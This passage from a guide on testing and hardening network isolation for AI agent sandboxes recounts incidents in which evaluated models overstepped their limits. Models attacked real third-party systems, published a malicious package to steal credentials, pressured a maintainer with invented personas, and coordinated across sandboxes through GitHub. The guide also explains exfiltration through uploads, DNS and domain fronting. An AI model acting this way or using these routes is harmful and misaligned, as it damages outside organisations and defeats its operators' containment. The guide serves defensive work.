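docker exec "$box" python3 check.py 172.31.2.90 443 |
  grep -q "before connecting: timed out"

# 5. Only now start the agent
docker exec "$box" AGENT
```

`set -eu` makes the script stop at the first check that fails. Step 2 confirms that the canary is running. The host isn't subject to the sandbox's rules, so if the host can reach canary C and the sandbox can't, the rules are almost certainly the reason.

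Step 4 adds about three seconds while the blocked connection times out. It tests only one internal path, so it can't replace the full test, but it would catch a firewall that hadn't loaded, a Docker network with no internet connection, and the subnet-wide exception from the earlier example.

Amazon has a similar probe for the sandboxes that grade agents' work. Before grading starts, the probe compares the sandbox's actual settings, including its network access, with those declared for the job. When engineers deliberately declared a wrong time limit and a wrong random seed on 240 pods, the probe rejected all 240, although this exercise didn't include a wrong network setting. The probe also found that the declared and actual memory limits differed in 116 of 7,514 stored readings, about 1.5%. Memory limits don't affect network access, but this result suggests that settings drift from their declared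 values fairly often.

The harder decision is what to do when the sandbox can't apply the rule. The tool described in *Network filter* depends on a helper program that carries the sandbox's traffic. On many older Linux kernels the helper starts normally but forwards nothing to the outside, so the tool runs a check of about 50 milliseconds before each session. If the helper is missing or limited, the tool follows one of three policies:

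| Policy | What happens if the filter can't run |
|---|---|
| `strict` | The sandbox doesn't start |
| `stricter` | The sandbox starts with tighter restrictions, if the computer supports them |
| `open` | The sandbox starts on the host's network with no filter, after a prominent warning |

The default is `open`, which is understandable for a researcher at a keyboard who can read the warning and decide whether to continue. It is a poor choice for unattended agents, because nobody is there to read the warning.

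Hawk refuses to start a run if the user has written rules for individual web requests and the installation has no proxy to enforce them. But if the user gives only a list of sites, Hawk starts the run without the proxy and allows every type of request to those sites, including uploads that the proxy would have refused.

### What the protection costs at start-up

*Sandman* gives the clearest figures for what these rules cost. Creating a single sandbox took a median of 2.2 seconds without network rules and 3.7 seconds with both the incoming and outgoing rules. Amazon also measured bursts of 10,000 requests:

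| Rules | Half of the sandboxes usable | All usable |
|---|---|---|
| None, three runs | 100–104 seconds | 237–282 seconds |
| Incoming and outgoing, one run | 154 seconds | 315 seconds |

An agent normally keeps its sandbox for a whole task, so the extra second and a half isn't added to every command. In the training steps that Amazon traced, waiting for the agents' sandboxes took at most 0.9% of the time. Waiting for new grading sandboxes took more, between 4.5% and 6.8%, because each lasts only as long as one set of tests.

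The block can also change an experiment's results. Of 500 correct solutions to programming tasks, 11 got a different grade when Amazon denied outgoing traffic, presumably because their tests needed the internet. Operators should run their ordinary workload under the new rules before relying on its results.

### Rejecting unsafe settings before a sandbox exists

A start-up probe can find a bad sandbox only after the sandbox has been created. In Kubernetes, an admission policy can reject it earlier, when someone submits its description. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides such a policy for the Agent Sandbox project. It rejects sandboxes configured to use the host's network devices, open a port on the host, carry a credential for the Kubernetes API or run with extra administrator powers.

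The policy applies the same checks to every container in the pod, including those that run briefly during setup, where an attacker could hide a dangerous setting. It comes with 18 automated tests. One checks that a safe sandbox is accepted, and the other 17 check that violations are rejected. The tests take about seven seconds on a temporary copy of the Kubernetes API, so an operator can run them after each change to the policy. The policy has no effect until a second file binds it to the cluster, so the operator should also submit a forbidden sandbox to the real cluster and check that Kubernetes rejects it.

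Lists of forbidden settings tend to have gaps. Version 2026.2.23 of the agent software OpenClaw refused to start a sandbox on the host's network, but according to GitLab's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026), it still let a sandbox join another container's network and reach any service that container could. Listing the permitted network settings and refusing everything else is safer.

Admission checks can also conflict with other protections. Two setup containers with permission to change network settings create Amazon's firewall rules, but the Agent Sandbox policy forbids that permission in every container. An operator who wants both would need to make a narrow exception for those two containers or enforce the network rules outside the pod.

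The admission policy doesn't check whether a network policy covers the sandbox or whether the cluster enforces it. A sandbox could pass every admission check and still connect to the company's database, so the start-up probe is still needed.

### When to repeat the test

In its report after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI argued that an organisation can't establish its security guarantees once and then rely on them. It noted that gaps often appear when people make several changes over days or weeks that each seem unrelated to security, without knowing what depends on them. Agents searching at machine speed may find such a gap before the next scheduled review.

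Most of the cases in this section support the argument. They also suggest which changes should trigger a full test:

| Change | How it could break the block |
|---|---|
| New version of the sandbox software | The new version enforces a setting differently |
| New network feature in the cluster | It turns off an existing filter, as in GKE |
| New policy, exception or proxy setting | It allows more than its author intended |
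| New container in a task | It opens the internet for its neighbours |
| Host restart or new kernel | The rules don't load, or a helper program stops working |
| IPv6 turned on | The rules cover only IPv4 |
| New VPN or link to another network | Internal systems appear at addresses outside the block list |
| New way of creating sandboxes | It applies the label but not the rules |

Release notes don't reliably show which upgrades matter. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports a second flaw in the network sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The flaw existed from the feature's general release on October 20, 2025, until Anthropic shipped a fix on March 31, 2026. The release notes reportedly didn't mention it, so anyone relying on them would have had no reason to retest the sandbox.

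The company should also run the full test on a schedule, perhaps every night, because it won't hear about every change and the test takes only a couple of minutes. The scheduled run should use a disposable sandbox on the real agent host with the policy in place. The baseline without the policy can stay on the spare host, for use after larger changes.

OpenAI goes further and recommends that organisations have their own AI agents continuously try to break the rules. It is building tools for this, although its first assessments went through its existing security teams. An attacking agent could find routes that nobody thought to put in a table, such as a chain of requests through a package service. But its results vary from run to run, so finding nothing one night doesn't prove much. The agent also needs its own containment. For a company with 20 employees, it is sensible to start with the fixed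 test and add an attacking agent or a hired specialist once or twice a year.

### Which blocked attempts should raise an alert

The firewall's log is worth reading outside of tests too. An agent doing ordinary programming under an internet-only policy has little reason to contact internal addresses, so blocked attempts are fairly rare. In the OpenAI incident, three attempts to reach outside sites through OpenAI's rebuilt package service returned errors on July 6. An agent got through about 35 hours later, so an alert on the failed attempts could have given responders more than a day to act.

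The small company could start with these responses and adjust them after a few weeks:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An internal canary records a connection from a sandbox | Stop every sandbox with the same policy, because the block has failed |
| A sandbox tries ten or more internal addresses or ports within a minute | Disconnect the sandbox and call the person on duty |
| A sandbox tries a management port on an internal machine | Disconnect the sandbox and call the person on duty |
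| A sandbox tries the metadata service | Call the person on duty |
| A sandbox makes one attempt at any other internal address | Record it and review it the next day |

The metadata alert will probably cause the most false alarms, because some cloud software tries that address automatically when it finds no other credentials. Setting `AWS_EC2_METADATA_DISABLED=true` in the sandbox stops Amazon's own tools from doing this, which makes any remaining attempts more suspicious.

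Every time the start-up script runs, it also logs a blocked attempt to reach canary C on port 443. The alert system should ignore that entry if it appears before the agent starts, but raise an alert if it is missing, because that would mean either the rule or the logging has stopped working.

Some logs are too incomplete to be relied on for noticing an attack in progress. Hawk's proxy records the requests it refuses, but only up to a limit, and METR warns that the log can lose records. Hawk's normal log command also leaves these records out, so an operator has to look for them in an archive. They can still help an investigation afterwards.

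OpenAI is adding tripwires (decoys that nothing legitimate should touch) and automated probes that regularly check its controls. The small company can use its canaries for both purposes if it leaves them running after the test.

### Who may stop a run

An alert helps little if the person who receives it can't act on it. In June, OpenAI's monitoring detected the port sweep, but the responders let the run continue. OpenAI's new procedure calls staff at any hour for the most serious alerts and lets them end the experiment themselves. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a run automatically if nobody answers.

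Under the 30-minute rule, doubt about an alert is a reason to pause. OpenAI will lose some legitimate runs this way, but a lost run does far less harm than another break-in.

Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent that can try many connections a second, so the small company should disconnect the sandbox first and investigate after that. The command `docker network disconnect bridge NAME` cuts a container off from Docker's default bridge but leaves its files and running programs in place for inspection. `docker pause NAME` then freezes the programs.

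The person on duty should be able to do both without asking whoever started the task, who has an interest in seeing it finish. Restarting should require the full test to pass again and then the agreement of the person responsible for the network policy. OpenAI's plan likewise requires clear authority to stop activity and to approve its return. For sensitive evaluations, METR offers an additional control: a person approves or rejects the agent's actions as they happen and can end a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

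## When internal addresses are blocked but the internet stays open

After the tester corrects the subnet-wide exception in the small company's test, all 26 connections to internal targets time out and the three public connections succeed, as planned. Many sandboxes should give this result, because several products come with an internet-only policy or something close to it.

The 26 timeouts are good evidence that code in the sandbox can't connect directly to the database, the office or the metadata service. The three successes are meant to show that the network works, but they also show that the sandbox can connect to a stranger's server. The public canary at 203.0.113.10 is an ordinary rented machine, and an attacker can rent one too.

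### What an open connection can carry

The sandbox holds whatever the agent is working on, such as the company's source code or a bug report containing a customer's details. Any program in the sandbox can send these files to an outside server on port 443. At the company's firewall, the transfer looks like any other encrypted connection to a public address. A program can also send out small amounts of data through DNS lookups.

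Outbound internet access can also let outsiders send instructions into the sandbox. Address translation normally stops them from opening a connection to it, but a malicious package inside can connect to its author's server and request its next command. The firewall lets the answer in because it is a reply. The agent may also follow instructions in a web page it reads.

The internet can also connect sandboxes that the operator meant to keep apart. AISI's *Incident Report* describes hacking tests in July 2026 in which one agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same task. It added instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The small company's test would miss this route because neither sandbox connects directly to the other.

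Code in the sandbox can attack other organisations too. Its traffic leaves from the company's public address, so a victim would trace the attack to the company.

### Ways back in from the internet

The block list stops the sandbox from connecting to internal machines directly. But the company's own staff and services reach some of those machines from outside, and anyone with the right credentials may be able to do the same:

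| Public entry point | What an attacker needs | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| VPN gateway | A VPN key or password | The office and the cloud network |
| Cloud provider's interface | Cloud credentials | Anything the credentials may read or change |
| Hosted code repository | A token that can upload code | The build server, which downloads and runs the code |
| Staff dashboard | A login, and an address the dashboard trusts | Customer records |

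If stolen cloud credentials include permission to start virtual machines, an attacker could use the provider's public API to start one inside 172.31.0.0/16, with a start-up script that connects to the database. The connection would succeed if the database allowed connections from the new machine's subnet. At most, one encrypted connection to the provider, on port 443, would pass through the sandbox's firewall.

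The code repository is a risk even if no credential leaks, because a coding agent often has permission to upload its work. If the build server automatically builds whatever the agent uploads, the agent can make the server run any command by changing a build file. The company can reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve changes before the build server runs them.

Adding the VPN gateway to the sandbox's block list is worthwhile, but code in the sandbox can still send a stolen key to an outside machine and connect from there, much as the agents at Hugging Face joined the VPN from a machine at Modal. The gateway therefore needs its own protection, such as short-lived credentials, a second login step or a limit on who may connect.

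Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls and Private Service Connect with sandboxes* explains how to set such a limit. An administrator draws a perimeter around a cloud service, and the service's interface blocks requests from the public internet unless they meet a condition, such as coming from the company's network. If the condition is that requests come from the company's public address, requests from sandboxes that share that address will meet it too, which is another reason to give sandboxes their own outgoing address.

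Companies can also lose track of their public entry points. METR (2026) reported that outside attackers systematically probed its public systems in May, and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. Two months earlier, attackers had stolen a key for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. METR found no sign that either group obtained sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses.

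### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that ran with the internet open, on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. A test of internal connections would presumably have passed, but all the known harm was to other organisations.

In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts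 and found no other case as serious.

| Model | How it came to attack a real system | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It was unable to abort its task | Systems belonging to third parties |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional company had the same name as a real website | Credentials, and a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python | 15 systems that installed the package, then a security company's database |
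| Internal research model | It couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | One company's public web application |

The Mythos 5 case shows how an attacker can get back in through a public entry point. One of the 15 systems was a scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware, so it runs strangers' code much as an agent sandbox does. The malicious package sent the scanner's credentials to an outside collection point, and Claude used them to enter the company's database from the internet. Blocking the scanner from the company's internal addresses would not have prevented this. The company also needed to block the scanner's outgoing connections or give it credentials that didn't work anywhere else.

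The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

### An instruction about access is not evidence of access

In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real systems mainly because the prompt had falsely told them they had no internet access, so they took the systems for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

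Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it, partly because the company was reachable from the exercise network. A model may therefore treat an open connection as permission to use it.

The prompts in all four cases made the same false claim, and the earliest incident happened about six months before Anthropic discovered the problem. Anyone could have checked the claim by running `check.py` against a public canary from inside the test machine. That connection is a negative control in a sandbox that should have no internet access, so it should fail.

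Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to run hacking tests with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's own interface, with the key kept outside the sandbox, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.

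Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". This is sensible because an instruction still applies if the network setting is wrong. The wording may also make a model less likely to dismiss a real website as part of a simulation. But the operator still needs the block, because a model can disobey an instruction and an instruction has no effect on a malicious package.

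Anthropic has also tested newer models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### When the open internet was deliberate

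In its July tests, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters for hacking requests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although it thought harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

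No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so an accurate report on internal connections would have missed the whole incident. AISI noticed only because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports on the follow-up investigations published in October. When Anthropic replayed the run from one particular point, Mythos 5 began attacking the project 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. The choice of model clearly matters, but an operator who changes models every few months shouldn't have to repeat such an investigation each time to know whether an open network is safe.

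These were all hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding assistant would attack strangers. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, but such filters don't control a program already running in the sandbox.

### Should the internet be open by default?

Vendors disagree about what a sandbox should be able to reach by default. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* says its open default lets code install packages and fetch data without any setup. E2B's *Internet access* describes the same default, and Google Cloud also allows internet access by default, but only internet access.

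There are good reasons to leave the internet open by default. Most programming tasks need packages or documentation, and a new user whose first installation fails may give up on the product. A default that is too strict can also backfire if frustrated users copy a rule that allows everything, as the reviewer of Agent Sandbox's policy feared.

METR takes the opposite approach with Hawk, which requires users to opt in to internet access. At Hawk's strict level, the person running the tests must name the permitted sites, and Hawk rejects any task that tries to enable internet access itself. This matters because the author of a downloaded task may not know, or care, what network it will run on.

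Docker has moved towards METR's position during 2026. Its older sandboxes allowed internet access automatically. Docker now asks users to choose a preset before their first sandbox runs, and the menu highlights the "Balanced" allowlist. Users can still choose "Open".

The strongest argument for blocking internet access by default is that people notice a rule that is too strict but not one that is too loose, which is also the argument for blocking internal addresses on every port. The January incident at Anthropic, for example, went unnoticed until August. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

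AISI now requires a justification each time it grants internet access in its hacking tests. Both AISI and Anthropic have unusual reasons for caution, so Docker's change is more relevant to a company with ordinary coding agents. An allowlist seems the better default for the small company, as long as someone can add a missing site quickly, because people will find a way around the policy if an exception takes a week.

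### What it costs to deny access

In the best measurement of this drawback, Amazon found that 11 of 500 correct solutions got a different grade without outgoing traffic. It graded every solution under 16 combinations of eight settings, including network access, memory and time zone. *Sandman* reports that only four other solutions changed grade, all because of processor limits.

Denying internet access affected 2.2% of the tasks. The effect is easy to miss because the grader returns an ordinary verdict instead of a network error. If a company tested one model with internet access and another without it, a gap of two percentage points between their scores could come entirely from the network policy.

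An open network can distort results too, because an agent might find the published solution online.

Amazon's remedy is to check each task under the intended settings before training starts. The known solution must pass, and an empty one must fail. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task, or 30 to 70 hours for 500 tasks. The company can then repair or remove the tasks that don't work offline.

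The 2.2% figure applies only to grading, where the software is already installed. An agent that has to install its own packages would fail much more often without a network. Before choosing a policy, the small company should test it on a few dozen of its own recent tasks.

### Narrowing access in steps

Switching from open internet access to no network access in one day would probably break a lot of work. The company can tighten the policy in steps and stop when the restrictions disrupt too much work.

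**Log first.** This line, added at the end of the `outgoing` chain, records every new connection that the existing rules don't block or specifically allow:

```
ct state new log prefix "sandbox-out "
```

After two weeks, the company will have a list of addresses and ports. Hostnames are more useful, and a proxy or DNS log can supply them. Docker's older *Network policies* page shows a log that counts the requests to each host. In one of Hawk's modes, the proxy also records the number of bytes in each connection, which helps reveal large uploads. Logging doesn't block any traffic, but it shows what the agents need to reach.

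**Operators should block ports that agents don't use.** Nearly all traffic in the log will probably use port 443, with some on port 80 and some name lookups, so blocking the rest is unlikely to interrupt much work.

The company should switch to an allowlist and add a site only if the log shows that agents use it and somebody can explain why. This requires a filter that can identify sites by name. Vercel's firewall reads the server name that a program sends unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. This also works for some programs that can't use a web proxy, such as database clients.

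Different agents can have different lists. Agent Sandbox shows how to attach a list to a sandbox's identity in Kubernetes, so an agent that only writes reports doesn't get access to GitHub just because a coding agent needs it.

**Access should be allowed only when the task needs it.** Tuttle argues that a connection should be temporary. In an example from Vercel, the sandbox starts with access to the whole internet so it can install packages and download its input data. The policy then allows only the model's gateway while the agent works, then only one storage site for the results, and finally blocks everything.

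In the first stage of that example, a malicious package could leave a program running after the installation that waits for the input data to arrive and sends it out while the internet is still open. It is safer to install the packages, restrict the network to the storage site, and only then download the data.

If the runtime is outside the sandbox and the packages are in the image, the agent may not need any connection, and the operator can remove the sandbox's network access. Vercel's strictest mode blocks DNS lookups as well, so the agent can't use them to leak data.

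On Vercel, a policy that contains only blocked ranges also blocks every address outside those ranges. Allowing 0.0.0.0/0 fixes this, but the sandbox can then reach every IPv4 address that no rule blocks, and any list of permitted domain names has no effect.

Docker warns that kits, add-ons that prepare a sandbox for a particular agent, can allow access to sites even under "Locked Down". In Docker's cloud version, the command that lists a sandbox's policy doesn't show every rule that applies. Docker therefore tells users to try a real connection and then read the log.

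### What an allowlist still lets through

An allowlist limits where the sandbox can connect, but a permitted site may accept data from anyone or host other people's files:

| Entry on the list | What it still permits | A narrower choice |
|---|---|---|
| A package registry | Uploading a package that contains stolen files | Allow downloads only |
| github.com | Reading instructions that strangers wrote, or posting data publicly | Allow downloads from the company's own repositories |
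| `*.blob.core.windows.net` | Sending data to any Azure customer's storage | Name one storage account |
| An address range | Contacting every site in the range, by address | Use names where possible |

Docker's "Balanced" preset includes the third entry, which covers all of Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage. Anyone with an Azure account can create storage that it covers, so an attacker can get an allowed address within minutes. Users who don't need the entry should add a rule to deny it.

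Allowing only downloads does not fully prevent data from leaving the sandbox. METR points out that a request to read a page can carry data in its path, query or headers. The site's owner, or anyone else who can read its logs, could recover that data. The risk is small with a large package registry and serious with a site that an attacker controls.

Filtering by domain name also doesn't show whose account a program is using. If the company allows a file-sharing service, code in the sandbox can log in with an attacker's key and upload files to the attacker's account. Hawk can add the company's credential to requests, but METR warns that a key sent in another part of the request may still reach the site.

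A program can get past a filter that checks site names by giving a permitted name when it opens an encrypted connection, then requesting a different site inside the connection, where the filter can't see. This technique, called domain fronting, works only if the server accepts the mismatched names, and Vercel notes that many providers don't. Vercel's firewall can prevent domain fronting by decrypting the request and replacing the inner name.

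Vercel lets users write rules for particular paths on a site, but requests that match no rule still go through. To allow only certain pages, the user has to add a final rule that rejects all other requests.

Even a loose allowlist would have made the worst of Anthropic's cases harder to carry out. Mythos 5 had to find an e-mail provider and register an account before it could publish its package, and an allowlist of package and documentation sites would probably have stopped it at that step. The same list might have done less against AISI's agents, which worked largely through GitHub.

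### Reporting two separate findings

Someone who reads only the first line of a test report, which may be "Sandbox isolated: pass", could reasonably think that company data can't leave. The report should therefore state whether the sandbox can reach internal addresses and whether it can reach the internet as two separate findings, each with its own evidence.

The three public connections in the earlier test are too few for the second finding. The tester can add these, using only servers and names that the tester controls:

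```
# Six ports on the public canary
for port in 22 443 5432 6443 8080 31000; do
  python3 check.py 203.0.113.10 $port
done

# One megabyte of zeros, sent to the tester's own web server
head -c 1000000 /dev/zero |
  curl -sS -m 20 --data-binary @- https://upload.example.net/

# A lookup that carries a marker to the tester's own name server
dig +time=3 +tries=1 marker-4821.canary.example.net
```

The web server should record the size of each upload. The tester also needs to run the name server for canary.example.net, because its log will show whether the marker arrived. Under the small company's current rules, all eight attempts should succeed.

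With these results and the longer internal test of 38 connections, the report could look like this:

| | Internal reach | Internet reach |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Blocked on every path tested | Open |
| Evidence | 37 of 38 connections timed out, and the canaries recorded none of them | The canary answered on all six ports, and the upload and the marker both arrived |
| Not tested | The IPv6 metadata address, which was off; routes through the package mirror | Whether monitoring would notice a large upload |
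| What could still happen | An attacker could enter through the VPN, the cloud interface or the code repository with stolen credentials | Code could send out the agent's files, take commands from outside or attack other organisations |
| Decision | Accepted by the network's owner | Accepted for three months by the owner of the source code, while the company builds an allowlist |

The network's owner can judge whether the database is safe, but the owner of the source code should decide whether to risk the code leaking over the internet. If open internet access has an end date, somebody has to reconsider it then, when the agents or their work may have changed.

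If the company adopts an allowlist, "Open" in the second column should become a list of the permitted sites and what the sandbox can do on each. The tester should then expect the upload, the marker lookup and the connections to the canary to fail, and should use a download from a permitted site as the positive control.

Whoever writes the agent's prompt should base it on the measured results. Under the current rules, they can tell the agent which sites not to use, but they can't truthfully say that it has no internet access.
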